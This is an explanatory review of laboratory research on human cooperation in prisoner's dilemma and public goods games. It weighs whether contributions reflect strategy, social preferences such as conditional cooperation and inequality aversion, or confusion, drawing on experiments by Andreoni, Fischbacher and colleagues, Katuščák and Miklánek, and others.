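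### When everyone knows the last round

When players know which round is last, backward induction gives self-interested players no reason to cooperate in any round, but people still cooperate. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) studied how this cooperation starts and breaks down. They reanalysed data on 340 people from five earlier experiments whose results seemed to conflict on whether practice leads people to defect sooner. They then ran a new experiment in which students played 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds.

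Experimenters tested a common explanation for cooperation in longer games, that people struggle to reason back through so many rounds. They compared an eight-round game in which cooperating was risky with a four-round game in which it was safer. They set the payoffs so that in both games, a player choosing between always defecting and grim (cooperating until her partner defects) needed to be about 42% confident that her partner would play grim. If the number of steps mattered in itself, people should have cooperated more in the eight-round game. First-round cooperation was mostly between 40% and 60% in both games, with no significant difference.

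In the safer eight-round game, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90% with practice, while cooperation in the last rounds collapsed. People had learned to cooperate up to some round, as long as their partner did too, and then to defect. If a partner will start defecting in round five, the best reply is to start in round four. Once people had settled on strategies like these, the first defection did move earlier, but so slowly that 30 games were not enough to reduce first-round cooperation.

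The experiment also suggests that average cooperation can rise without players' plans becoming more cooperative. Suppose a player plans to cooperate for four rounds and then defect, but at first follows this plan in only 60% of her games and sometimes defects too early in the rest. As she follows it more consistently, she will cooperate more in the early rounds, although her plan has not changed. Embrey and colleagues think this kind of learning explains much of the apparent disagreement between the earlier experiments.

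### One rate, several causes

The main objection to the behavioural definition is that strategy, concern for the partner and error can all produce the same cooperation rate. The fact that 40% of people cooperated in a first round, for example, does not show why they did.

Some cooperation may well be error, even in simple games. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had 100 students and 149 online workers play against a computer that they knew would use the grim strategy. The screen showed the computer's next move before they chose, so players had little reason to be generous and no reason to wonder what their partner would do. At δ = 0.4, below the equilibrium threshold of 0.5, more than half of each group cooperated in the first round, although defecting would have earned them more. About half of the participants also cooperated at least once after they had defected,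 which could only lose them money because the computer would never cooperate again.

Among the students, first-round cooperation rose from about 10% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7, so they were not choosing at random. Duffy and colleagues suggest that people respond to the payoffs imperfectly and fall back on what usually works outside the laboratory, especially if they find the problem hard. Some apparent errors may therefore come from habit.

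A defender of the behavioural definition can accept all of this and reply that a rate measures how much people cooperated, while why they cooperated is a separate question that needs separate measures. If the definition included the motive, researchers would have to settle that disputed question before they could count any choice as cooperation. They could not report that self-interested people cooperate more when they expect to meet again, because those people's choices would not qualify as cooperation. A defender who takes this position must not call one group kinder than another merely because its rate is higher.

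Separate measures of motive exist. Reuben and Suetens (2012) let players in a randomly ending game choose one move to apply if the round was the last and another if it was not. Players cooperated less if the round was the last, as one would expect if they were cooperating to influence their partner's later moves. Few cooperated in a last round even when they knew their partner was cooperating.

Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, used the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to share with another who has no say. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that people who shared more were also more likely to cooperate in repeated games where δ was too low to sustain cooperation between self-interested players. Where δ was high enough, sharing and cooperation were unrelated, and most players said they mainly wanted to earn the most points in the long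 run. A player's cooperation is therefore some evidence of her generosity when the game will probably end soon, but very little when it will probably go on.

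## Second view: contributions show social preferences, chiefly conditional cooperation

Many economists interpret giving in a one-shot public goods game much as they interpret sharing in a dictator game. There are no later rounds in which others could repay a player who gives. If she understands that every token she gives costs her money, she must care about something besides her own earnings, such as the other players' income, a fair division or reciprocity. Experimenters who hold this view use worked examples and control questions to make sure players know what giving costs.

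A single contribution does not reveal which preference a player has. Someone who gives 8 of her 20 tokens may want to give 8 whatever the others do, may want to match the others and expect them to give 8, or may want to give half as much as they do and expect them to give 16. A player who wants to match the others but expects them to give nothing will also give nothing, and will look like a free rider. To tell these players apart, an experimenter needs to know what each would give at every level of the others' contributions.

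### The strategy method

In the strategy method, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967, people state what they would do in each possible situation before they know which one has arisen. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) adapted it to the linear public goods game. Groups of four played once, with 20 tokens per player and an MPCR of 0.4. The participants were 44 students at the University of Zurich, none of them in economics, who all answered ten control questions correctly before they began.

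Each student then made two kinds of decision, with no time limit. She first chose an unconditional contribution, the single number of tokens players choose in the ordinary game. She then filled in a 21-row table with the amount she would give for each possible average contribution by the other three members, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 20.

After everyone had decided, a participant threw a four-sided die to pick one member of each group. That member contributed the amount given by their table, and the other three contributed their unconditional amounts. Suppose the four members choose unconditional contributions of 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the die picks the member who chose 10. The other three contribute 6 on average, so her contribution is the amount she entered in her table for an average of 6. If she entered 5, she contributes 5 instead of 10. The shared account then holds 4 + 6 + 8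 + 5 = 23 tokens and pays each member 9.2, so she earns 20 − 5 + 9.2 = 24.2.

This rule gave people a reason to take both decisions seriously. A student's unconditional choice had a three-in-four chance of counting, and her table had a one-in-four chance. She did not know which row would apply, so a careless or boastful entry in any row could cost her money.

Giving nothing is still the dominant strategy, so a self-interested player who understands the game will enter zero in all 21 rows. Her expectations about the others do not matter, because each row is for a given contribution by them. The table therefore measures her willingness to contribute separately from her expectations, whereas her unconditional choice depends on both.

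### The types

Fischbacher and colleagues sorted the students by the shape of their tables:

| Type | Entries in the table | Students | Mean unconditional contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | Rise with the others' average | 22 (50%) | 8.4 |
| Free rider | Zero in every row | 13 (30%) | 2.0 |
| Hump-shaped | Rise until the others give about 10, then fall | 6 (14%) | 9.0 |
| Other | One token in every row, or no clear pattern | 3 (7%) | 12.7 |

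Most conditional cooperators did not fully match the others' average contribution. Only four of the 22 matched it exactly in every row, and only 11.9% of the group's entries were above it. Fischbacher and colleagues call this "conditional cooperation with a self-serving bias" and suggest that it helps explain why contributions fall in repeated games.

The free riders' unconditional contributions are harder to explain. These players gave an average of 2 tokens, although they had entered zero in every row of their tables. A selfish player might give to get the member whose table counts to contribute more. But each token costs her 0.6 net and raises the average that member responds to by only a third of a token. If that member matches the average exactly, the giver gets back about 0.13 of a token. So giving would lose her money unless she expected a far stronger response than the tables showed.

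The sample had only 44 students, so the true share of conditional cooperators could easily have been 15 percentage points higher or lower. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, collected 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. Researchers had not always used the same criteria for the types, so Thöni and Volk reclassified everyone with a single set of rules. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people gave the same positive amount in every row.

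The classification rules count a player as a conditional cooperator if her entries rise at some point and never fall, or if the correlation between her entries and the others' average is at least 0.5. A player who enters zero in twenty rows and one token in the last is therefore classified the same way as a player who matches the others' average exactly. The share of conditional cooperators thus measures how many people respond to others, but not how strongly.

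### The same schedules in different countries

Most of this evidence comes from a few rich countries. Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023) report in *The behavioral mechanisms of voluntary cooperation across culturally diverse societies* that 16 of the 18 studies Thöni and Volk considered took place in the United States, Britain, Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands and Denmark. But the results from elsewhere are similar. Herrmann and Thöni (2009) found about the same share of conditional cooperators in Russia as Fischbacher and colleagues had found in Zurich, although the shares of the other types differed. Experiments in Vietnam and Colombia and among community forest groups in Ethiopia also gave results close to the Western ones.

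Weber and colleagues ran the same one-shot game with students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey, and also asked each student how much she expected the others to give. They could then predict her unconditional contribution by looking up that number in her table. If two players would both give half of what the others give, but one expects an average of 16 and the other expects 6, the first should give 8 and the second 3.

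Contributions were lower in Morocco and Turkey, yet students there filled in much the same tables as the American and British students. Most of the difference in contributions came from what the students expected of others. Bigoni and colleagues (2019) also found that northern and southern Italians were about equally willing to cooperate conditionally, but northerners expected more from other people. A low cooperation rate is therefore weak evidence that people care less about others, because they may instead expect others to cooperate less.

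These expectations must come from outside the laboratory, because the students played once with strangers. In the World Values Survey, 5% of people in Britain and 6% in the United States thought most people were trying to take advantage of them, compared with 14% in Turkey and 20% in Morocco.

### Which motives fit a rising schedule

An altruist cares about what other people earn. In the Zurich game, a token costs her 0.6 net and brings the others 1.2, so she will give if she values their money at least half as much as her own. These amounts are the same in every row, so if her concern for the others doesn't change as they earn more, she should give everything in all 21 rows or nothing in any of them.

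Warm glow is the pleasure of giving, apart from what the gift achieves. Gächter (2007) points out in *Conditional Cooperation* that neither altruism nor warm glow depends on whether others cooperate. Both would lead people to give a constant positive amount, which Thöni and Volk found to be very rare. Either could still explain why some conditional cooperators give a little even when others give nothing. Gächter also describes an experiment in which Palfrey and Prisbrey (1997) tested these motives against error. They found some evidence of warm glow and an important role for errors, but no sign that altruism explained contributions.

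Other motives would lead a player to give more when others give more. A reciprocal player returns kindness, and she takes a high average contribution as a sign that her groupmates meant well. A conformist copies others, either because she thinks their behavior is the norm or because she thinks they may know something about the best choice. An inequality-averse player dislikes earning more or less than the others, whether or not anyone intended the difference. If her groupmates give a lot and she gives little, she earns much more than they do, and she can narrow that gap by giving more.

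### How strongly a player must dislike being ahead

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, put inequality aversion into a formula. If xᵢ is player i's earnings and there are n players, her utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [α/(n − 1)] Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [β/(n − 1)] Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over the other players j. The number α measures how much she dislikes being behind and β how much she dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is below 1 and no greater than α, so people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead.

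Suppose that the other three players each give all 20 tokens and she gives g. Everyone receives the same amount from the shared account, so earnings differ only by what people keep. She keeps 20 − g and the others keep nothing, which puts her ahead of each of them by 20 − g. With m as the MPCR, her utility is

20 − g + m(60 + g) − β(20 − g).

If she gives one more token, her utility changes by −1 + m + β. She loses the token, gets m back from the account, and narrows her lead over everyone by one token, which is worth β to her. Giving is worthwhile only if

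β ≥ 1 − m.

At an MPCR of 0.4, a player will give everything when the other three do only if her β is at least 0.6, meaning she would lose 60 cents to reduce her lead by a dollar. If she keeps everything, she earns 44 tokens while each of the others earns 24, and her utility is 44 − 20β. If she gives everything, all four players earn 32, so the two choices are equally good when β = 0.6.

The threshold is the same if the others each give a smaller amount, such as 10. A player then gives 10 if her β is above the threshold and nothing if it is below. Nobody gives more than 10, because each extra token would cost the giver money and put her behind the others.

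However, the table shows only the average of the others' contributions, which may differ from one another. Suppose they gave 4, 6 and 8. With the assumptions above and an MPCR of 0.4, an inequality-averse player would never give more than 4, the lowest of their contributions. A fifth token would narrow her lead over two people but put her behind the third, and the benefit would not cover the cost of 0.6. A player who suspects that contributions vary may therefore enter less than the average, as most of the conditional cooperators in Zurich did. Their self-serving bias is compatible with inequality aversion, although the formula alone does not show that inequality aversion was their reason.

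### When the payoffs change

If conditional cooperation comes from a preference like this, the same person should cooperate in some games and free ride in others. Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022), in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, tested this with games in which one player moves first and the other responds. In such a game, an inequality-averse second player returns cooperation only if β is at least

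(T − R)/(T − S).

For two players who give everything or nothing to a shared account, this is again 1 − m. In the earlier example with 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.6, it is (32 − 24)/(32 − 12) = 0.4.

The 138 participants, all in the United States, played eight of these games online and stated how they would respond to each possible first move. R was always 500, T was 600 or 800, and the other payoffs varied too. The thresholds for β ran from about 0.17 to 0.48. A person with a β of 0.3 should therefore return cooperation in the four games where T was 600 and defect in the four where it was 800.

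Only 26% of people kept the same strategy in all eight games. Half of these always defected, and the other half always cooperated if the first player had cooperated and defected if the first player had defected. People were more likely to return cooperation when defecting would gain them less and when it would cost the first player more, as the formula predicts. At most 13% of people could have been returning cooperation as a matter of principle, since that would mean doing so in every game.

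But players who choose partly at random could produce a similar pattern. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2024) therefore ran a further study, reported in *Social preferences and the variability of conditional cooperation*, in which people played 64 games. They estimated the noise in each person's choices and the weight that person placed on others' earnings. For most people, this weight was significantly above zero.

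The public goods experiments fit the inequality-aversion model less well. The threshold 1 − m falls as the MPCR rises, so experiments with a higher MPCR should find more conditional cooperators. Yet Gächter and colleagues note that the share of conditional cooperators was quite similar across the 17 studies in the pooled analysis, which used different MPCRs and group sizes. The studies also had different participants, and differences between them may have hidden part of the effect.

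People's strategies are somewhat stable across repeated tests when the payoffs stay the same. Gächter and colleagues describe an experiment by Volk and colleagues (2012), who elicited people's strategies in a public goods game three times over five months. Half of the participants chose the same strategy each time, and 71% of those were conditional cooperators. In another experiment, with five repetitions, only 37% kept the same strategy throughout. Eichenseer and Moser (2020) found in *Conditional cooperation: Type stability across games* that people who cooperated conditionally in a sequential prisoner's dilemma also tended to do so in a public goods game.

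### Separating the motives

Reciprocity, conformity and inequality aversion can all produce the same rising schedule. To separate them, Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, changed how the other players' contributions came about. They had 191 students in Prague play in groups of four, with 10 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.75. The students first tried out different contributions on a simulator that showed everyone's earnings. After an unconditional choice, each student filled in four contribution tables in random order:

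| Source of the other three contributions | Number shown in each row | Slope | Conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The groupmates' own choices | Their average | 0.495 | 57.6% |
| Choices by three people outside the group | Their average | 0.492 | 56.0% |
| Random draws by a computer | Their average | 0.440 | 52.9% |
| Random draws by a computer | Average of three unrelated random numbers | 0.322 | 40.8% |

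The slope is the average number of extra tokens a student gave for each one-token increase in the number in the row. With the standard table, it was about half a token.

When the computer copies outsiders' choices, a high average no longer shows that the groupmates were kind, so a reciprocal player has no reason to reward them. The slope hardly changed in this case. When the computer draws the contributions at random, they no longer reflect anyone's decision, so a conformist has nobody to copy. This lowered the slope by 0.052, a borderline significant difference. An inequality-averse player should still respond to random contributions, because they determine who earns more.

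In the last table, the number in each row is unrelated to what anyone contributes, so an inequality-averse player cannot use it to equalize earnings. The slope fell by a further 0.118, but students still gave almost a third of a token more for each one-token increase in that number.

Katuščák and Miklánek treat the successive drops in the slope as the effects of the separate motives. They attribute about a quarter of the slope in the standard table to inequality aversion, a tenth to conformity and almost none to reciprocity. They put the remaining two thirds down to other factors, mainly confusion and anchoring, which is the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a decision.

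Students who saw the meaningless number in their first table had an even higher slope with it, 0.473, which is evidence against the explanation that students stopped reading carefully after several similar tables. Katuščák and Miklánek also ran a new experiment in which 120 students each filled in only one table, with clearer instructions and a quiz. The slope was 0.475 for the standard table and 0.282 for the meaningless number, so residual factors accounted for 59% of the standard slope. Among students who answered every quiz question about the table correctly, the slopes were 0.542 and 0.243, which reduces the residual share to 45%.

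Students may also have guessed that the experimenter wanted their entries to rise. Katuščák and Miklánek estimate, using an earlier study of how far people try to please experimenters, that such a guess could explain at most 22% of the slope for the meaningless number.

The small role of reciprocity is surprising because people often describe conditional cooperation as returning a favour, but giving in this game is not purely a favour. If three groupmates each give one more token, each gets back 3 × 0.75 = 2.25, so they gain even if the fourth player gives nothing. Results from other experiments are mixed. Bardsley and Sausgruber (2005) estimated that reciprocity had twice the effect of conformity, although Katuščák and Miklánek argue that that study's design understated conformity. Cappelletti and colleagues (2011) found, as in Prague, that inequality aversion and anchoring mattered much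 more than reciprocity.

The Prague percentages depend on the payoffs. At an MPCR of 0.75, a player will match full contributors if her β is at least 0.25, whereas the threshold in Zurich was 0.6, so inequality aversion was unusually likely to show up in Prague. The calculation also assumes that the motives add up, and that people who respond to strangers' choices are conforming rather than passing on kindness to someone new.

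The percentages also don't show how much of all giving was a mistake, because they divide up only the slope and leave out any giving that stays constant across rows. When the number became meaningless, the share of students who gave a constant positive amount, as an altruist who understood the table would, rose from 7.3% to 17.3%.

### What a schedule assumes about understanding

Since the game is played once and each row states what the others gave, a rising schedule cannot come from hopes about later rounds or guesses about other people. Either the player is willing to give up money in response to what others do, or she does not realize she is giving it up. To infer a social preference from her schedule, a researcher must therefore assume she knows that contributing nothing would earn her the most in every row.

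Passing the control questions is only partial evidence for this assumption. A student can correctly calculate everyone's earnings from a given set of contributions without noticing that she would always earn more by keeping her tokens. In the second Prague experiment, 29% of the students who passed the quiz still counted as conditional cooperators when the number in the row was meaningless.

The table may itself encourage people to enter higher contributions when others contribute more. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) suggest that people asked for a separate answer at each level of the others' contributions may assume that their answers should vary with the level. That study and Ferraro and Vossler (2010) both found about the same share of conditional cooperators when the other players were computers, which nobody could treat kindly or unfairly.

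## Third view: many contributions are mistakes by self-interested players

In the linear game, the selfish choice is to give nothing. Nobody can give less, so the experimenter records any mistake by a self-interested player as cooperation. Suppose every player is self-interested, but 30% choose a contribution from 0 to 20 tokens at random and the other 70% give nothing. The random contributions average 10 tokens, so the mean across all players is 0.3 × 10 = 3 tokens, a cooperation rate of 15%.

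Andreoni (1995) used this boundary argument in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* to explain why public goods games look unusual. In experiments on oligopoly or shared resources, the selfish prediction lies inside the range of possible choices, so people can err in both directions, and the results come much closer to the prediction. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996) likewise note that people over-contribute little or not at all in public goods experiments that allow errors in both directions.

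Mistakes can also explain changes in the cooperation rate. If practice cuts the share of random choosers from 30% to 10%, the rate falls from 15% to 5%, although nobody has become less generous. Burton-Chellew and Guérin use the term "confused learners" for such players, who find the best choice by watching their own earnings. In *Prosocial preferences do not explain human cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and West (2012) object that researchers have inferred prosocial preferences after the fact from the results of these games.

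Random choice can't fully explain first-round contributions, though. They are typically 40–60%, and the average would be only 50% even if every player chose at random. If confusion is the explanation, some mistakes must also lean towards giving.

It does better at explaining why contributions rise with the MPCR. Mistakes should be more common when they are cheap, a point that Goeree and colleagues (2002) raise about noisy behaviour. Economists often model this with a logit rule. If giving costs a player c tokens and μ measures how careless she is, she gives with probability

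1/(1 + exp(c/μ)).

If a player can give only all 20 tokens or none, the cost of giving, c, is 5 at an MPCR of 0.75 and 14 at an MPCR of 0.3. With μ = 10, she gives 38% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second, even if she doesn't care about the others. But under this rule she never gives more than half the time if giving costs her anything. The 1984 groups with an MPCR of 0.75 contributed 57–59% on average, so this kind of carelessness can't fully explain their contributions.

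### Different ways to be confused

Some players get the arithmetic wrong, for instance by mistaking the group's return from a token for their own. A player who makes this mistake may give everything in every round until she notices it, which is different from choosing at random.

Another player calculates the payoffs correctly but believes that her choice will change what the others do in the same round. Suppose that she is in a group of four with an MPCR of 0.4. If she thinks that each token she gives will lead each of the other three to give s more, she expects to get back

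0.4 × (1 + 3s).

This exceeds 1 when s is above 0.5. In fact s is zero, because the others choose without seeing her decision. A player who gives because she expects similar people to reason as she does is less clearly mistaken. Her choice may be some evidence of theirs even though it cannot influence them.

Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, wanted to separate confusion about the incentives from players' belief that they could influence what others gave. In sessions with computer partners, they told each player how much the computers would contribute before she chose her own contribution.

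A third mistake is to treat a one-shot game as repeated. Outside the laboratory, people often meet again, so early generosity can benefit them later. A player may carry this habit of generosity into a single game with strangers she will never identify, even if she can answer every question about the payoffs correctly. In a group that stays together for ten rounds, however, the same contribution might be a sensible way to earn more in later rounds, so it would not show confusion.

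### Paying people by rank

Andreoni tried to measure confusion by removing the reasons for kindness. He recruited 120 students from economics classes and assigned 40 to each of three conditions. They played ten rounds in groups of five, which he reshuffled every round. Each player had 60 tokens per round and earned one cent for each token kept. The MPCR was 0.5.

In the Regular condition, he paid students what they earned in the game. In the Rank condition, he paid them according to how their earnings ranked in their group. The top earner received 95 cents, the next 87, then 80, 73 and 65. Students who tied split the payments for their places equally.

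Under this rule, students still finish first by giving nothing, but the group can no longer gain by cooperating. In the Regular condition, each student earns $1.50 if all five give everything and 60 cents if nobody gives. In the Rank condition, all five tie in both cases and receive 80 cents each. Andreoni also kept the cost of giving similar in the two conditions. Giving all 60 tokens costs a student 30 cents in the Regular condition, which is also the gap between first and last place in the Rank condition.

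Knowing their rank might affect students' behaviour even if it didn't determine their pay, so Andreoni added a condition called RegRank, in which they saw their rank but received their ordinary earnings.

| | Regular | RegRank | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean contribution, round 1 | 56% | 46% | 33% |
| Mean contribution, round 10 | 27% | 9% | 5% |
| Mean contribution, all rounds | 44% | 23% | 13% |
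| Students giving anything, average round | 72% | 57% | 26% |

Andreoni based his estimates on the last row. He treated students who gave in the Rank condition as confused. RegRank and Rank differ only in how he paid people, so he attributed the extra givers in RegRank to kindness. The additional givers in the Regular condition could be confused or kind, because seeing one's rank might clear up confusion or discourage kindness.

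By this measure, an average of 33% of cooperative choices over the ten rounds came from confusion, 43% came from kindness, and 23% could have come from either. Andreoni summarized this as about half kindness and half confusion. The share attributed to confusion fell from 81% in the first round to 27% in the fifth and 14% in the tenth.

These percentages count people who gave anything at all, so a student who gave one token counts as much as one who gave 60. Counting tokens makes the bounds much wider. The average contribution in the Rank condition was 28% of that in the Regular condition, and the difference between RegRank and Rank was another 23% of the Regular average. The remaining 48% could be due to either kindness or mistakes, so kindness could account for 23% to 72% of the tokens.

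Houser and Kurzban criticized the bounds as too loose to explain the later rounds, in which about 38% of cooperative choices could be either. In the first round, more students gave in RegRank than in Regular, so the "either" share came out at minus 13%. A difference of only four people out of 40 produced this result, so the estimates depend heavily on the three groups being alike.

Andreoni acknowledged that his design could overstate confusion, because payment by rank is harder to understand and because his method counts any kindness people still show under it as error. For example, the method classified one student in the Rank condition as confused, although he had kept everything for the first half of the session and then given everything to "give others a chance".

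The design can also understate confusion, because it removes the reasons some confused players have for giving. For example, a student may wrongly believe that the others will match her contribution. In RegRank, she gives because she thinks matching will make her richer. In the Rank condition, matching would only produce a five-way tie at 80 cents, so she has no reason to give. A student who treats strangers as long-term partners will also give in RegRank and stop in Rank. Andreoni's comparison would count both students as kind, so the true figure for kindness could be lower than his 43%.

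His questionnaire provides better evidence against simple arithmetic error. After the last round, he asked students which choice would earn the most in two hypothetical situations, and only two students in each condition answered incorrectly. In the Regular condition, 22 of the 40 students gave something in the final round, including the two who answered incorrectly. The other 20 gave even though they could identify the choice that earned the most, at least once the questions prompted them to think about it. But a student who gave out of habit could also have answered correctly.

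### Varying what a kept token is worth

Andreoni compared different people under different payment rules. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1997), in *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments*, observed how each person's choices changed with the cost of giving. An earlier version of their study, *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments* (1993), describes the design. Players were in groups of four, and each token a player gave paid every member V points. A kept token paid only its owner r points, and the computer drew a new r from 1 to 20 for each player in every round. V was 3, 6, 10 or 15, depending on the treatment.

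A selfish player should give when r is below V and keep when r is above it. Both cases are common, so a mistake can now lower contributions as well as raise them.

The design also separates warm glow from altruism. Giving a token costs a player r − V and brings the other three players 3V between them. If she gets a warm glow worth w points from each token she gives, she gives when

r < V + w.

If she is an altruist who values others' points at a fraction a of her own, she gives when

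r < V + 3aV.

With V = 6, a player with w = 3 and a player with a = 1/6 both give whenever r is below 9. When V rises to 10, the first player's cutoff rises to 13. The second player's rises further, to 15, because her gift now does more good for others. A player who gives when r is 14 but keeps when r is 8, with V unchanged, fits neither pattern, so at least one of those choices looks like an error.

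Palfrey and Prisbrey rejected an altruism effect and found that the warm glow varied between people and was small on average. In the earlier version, players rarely kept a token when they would have earned more by giving it (4% of decisions). When V was 3, giving a token worth more than 12 cost the giver more than the whole group received. Players did this about as rarely, and experienced players did it only once in 129 opportunities.

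Many players followed their own interest. In 118 of 256 ten-round sequences, the player never made a choice against it. In comparable data from Isaac and Walker, where the value of a kept token did not change, this happened in only 7 of 76 cases.

Palfrey and Prisbrey could not fully explain that difference. When they ran a session with a fixed value, they got the usual high and declining contributions, so their procedures were not the cause. Showing players each other's token values did not increase giving. They suggest that a new value in every round may help people learn faster or keep them from getting bored. If so, some of the confusion in standard experiments comes from using a single fixed value.

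Their results still do not show how much giving is deliberate. A player who consistently overestimates the return from giving will have a cutoff above V, just like a player with a warm glow. The 1993 estimates give some reason to suspect such overestimates. Newcomers were equally likely to give or keep when r was 1.64 times V, and experienced players when it was 1.40 times V. Practice should correct a misreading of the payoffs, but it is less obvious why it would weaken a taste for giving. Players may, however, have lost some of that taste as they learned how others behaved.

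### Moving the selfish optimum

Experimenters can move the selfish optimum away from zero by making additional kept tokens worth less. For example, a player might have 20 tokens, with the first 13 she keeps worth 1 each and any others she keeps worth 0.2. If the MPCR is 0.4, she earns the most by keeping 13 and contributing 7.

Random mistakes then have a different effect. If 30% of players choose at random from 0 to 20 and the rest choose the selfish optimum, the average contributions are:

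| Selfish optimum | Average contribution | Difference from optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | +3.0 |
| 7 | 7.9 | +0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 13 | 12.1 | −0.9 |
| 20 | 17.0 | −3.0 |

Keser (1996) and Sefton and Steinberg (1996) ran games with an optimum inside the range, and in both experiments people gave more than the optimum on average. The boundary at zero therefore doesn't fully explain over-contribution. But as the table shows, random mistakes still raise the average when the optimum is in the lower half of the range, as it was in Keser's game. Giving above an optimum in the upper half would be better evidence of kindness, since random choices would lower the average.

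An average close to the optimum does not rule out kindness either. Andreoni describes an earlier experiment in which he taxed some players and added the money to the public good. Self-interested players would have cut their contributions by the amount of the tax, leaving the total unchanged. But taxed players provided significantly more in total than untaxed ones, as they would if they enjoyed giving. Neither group on its own differed significantly from what self-interested players were predicted to provide, so an experiment with only one of the groups would have missed the effect.

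When the MPCR is above 1, both selfish and altruistic players do best by giving everything. Saijo and Yamaguchi (1992) ran such a game in Japan with groups of seven. Players earned only 0.7 times as much from keeping a token as from giving it, but they gave just 58% of their tokens. In 55% of decisions they gave some but not all of their tokens, the same share as in a version where keeping a token earned more than giving it.

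Palfrey and Prisbrey saw a 96% contribution rate when giving was in a player's own interest, so the Japanese result may depend on details of the experiment. Saijo and Yamaguchi allowed only 20 seconds per decision and found that the wording of the instructions mattered. They suggested a cultural difference between Japan and the United States. Palfrey and Prisbrey doubted this but had no better explanation.

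Kümmerli, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2010), in *Resistance to extreme strategies, rather than prosocial preferences, can explain human cooperation*, also tested a game in which players earned the most by contributing everything. People gave more than in the ordinary game, but still not everything. Kümmerli and colleagues concluded that people tend to avoid both extremes. This is probably the best evidence for the confusion account, because that tendency explains both why people give in the ordinary game and why they hold some back when giving everything would earn them more, while kindness explains only the giving.

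However, some people may have kept tokens on purpose. In Saijo and Yamaguchi's game, giving a token earned the giver about 0.43 more than keeping it, but it also earned each of the others 1.43. Giving made the giver richer but put her one token further behind everyone else. A competitive player might keep the token for that reason, and the participants in the study by Kümmerli and colleagues did still see their groupmates as competitors.

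A fair-minded player might also refuse to contribute at an MPCR of 1.43. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, giving one more token than the others changes her utility by −1 + m − α, where m is the MPCR and α measures how much she dislikes being behind. She will not give more than the others if α is above 0.43. Players who match others' contributions at an MPCR of 0.4 have a β, which measures dislike of being ahead, of at least 0.6. Their α is also at least 0.6, because the model assumes that α is at least as large as β. These players would hold back at an MPCR of 1.43 if they expected the others to hold back.

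An experimenter could test this explanation by asking each player what she would give if everyone else gave everything. A fair-minded player would then give everything too, because doing so would no longer leave her behind the others. A player who kept some tokens would be either misunderstanding the payoffs or trying to finish ahead.

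## Do people contribute when only computers play, or once they understand the game?

A player whose three groupmates are computer programs can't make anyone else richer by contributing. At an MPCR of 0.4, each token she contributes still costs her 0.6 tokens, but the 1.2 tokens that three other people would have received go to nobody. Altruism, reciprocity and inequality aversion therefore give her no reason to contribute. On the confusion view, if she contributes anyway, it is because she hasn't noticed that contributing loses her money.

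Researchers often use the computer game to measure confusion. They attribute the average contribution to computers to confusion, and any extra that people give when playing with other people to social motives. This assumes that only confusion makes people give to computers, and that people are equally confused whoever they play with.

### Ten rounds with three computers

Houser and Kurzban had 52 undergraduates at the University of Arizona play ten rounds with 50 tokens per round and an MPCR of 0.5. Twenty played in five groups of four, and each of the other 32 played with three computers. In every round, the computers together gave three quarters of what an average group of four people had given in that round. In the first round, for example, the groups of people gave 124 tokens on average, so the computers gave 93. The experimenters reminded players before each round that their choices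 would not affect the computers.

| Share of tokens contributed | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| All ten rounds | 52.8% | 28.6% |
| First round | 62% | 46% |
| Last round | 51% | 14% |

Dividing 28.6 by 52.8 gives 54%, so Houser and Kurzban concluded that confusion accounts for about half of the contributions in the ordinary game. The same calculation gives 74% for the first round and 27% for the last.

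The gap between the two columns is less convincing as a measure of kindness. It grew from 16 percentage points to 37, which would mean people became more than twice as kind in about half an hour. Players with computers may instead have learned faster, because they knew the others' contributions before they chose and could see the incentives more easily. Houser and Kurzban recognized this and thought their design might understate confusion in the ordinary game. They also had only five groups of people, whose contributions were at the high end of what similar experiments find.

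Participants may also have given to computers to save the experimenter money, or to avoid looking greedy to someone who could see their choices. Being polite in this way cost the average player with computers only about 72 cents over the whole session. But contributions fell by more than two thirds even though the experimenter could see their choices in every round. When Andreoni paid students by rank, each group's total pay was fixed, so giving saved him nothing. Some students still gave, which counts against the idea that people give to save the experimenter money.

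### Conditional cooperation with computers

Ferraro and Vossler (2010) and Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West used the strategy method with participants who played only with computers, and found about as many conditional cooperators as in experiments with people. According to Katuščák and Miklánek, about half the participants in each study were conditional cooperators, although everyone had answered control questions before playing.

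In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West found that people's behaviour with computers correlated with their behaviour with other people, and that those who misunderstood how to maximize their income cooperated more. In a University of Oxford press release, *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), Burton-Chellew said that many apparent conditional cooperators seemed to think generosity would make them money.

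A selfish player who misunderstands the game can end up giving more when others give more. For example, if she thinks the shared account pays off only when enough people give, she will give when the others give a lot and keep her tokens when they give little. She will do the same when the other players are computers.

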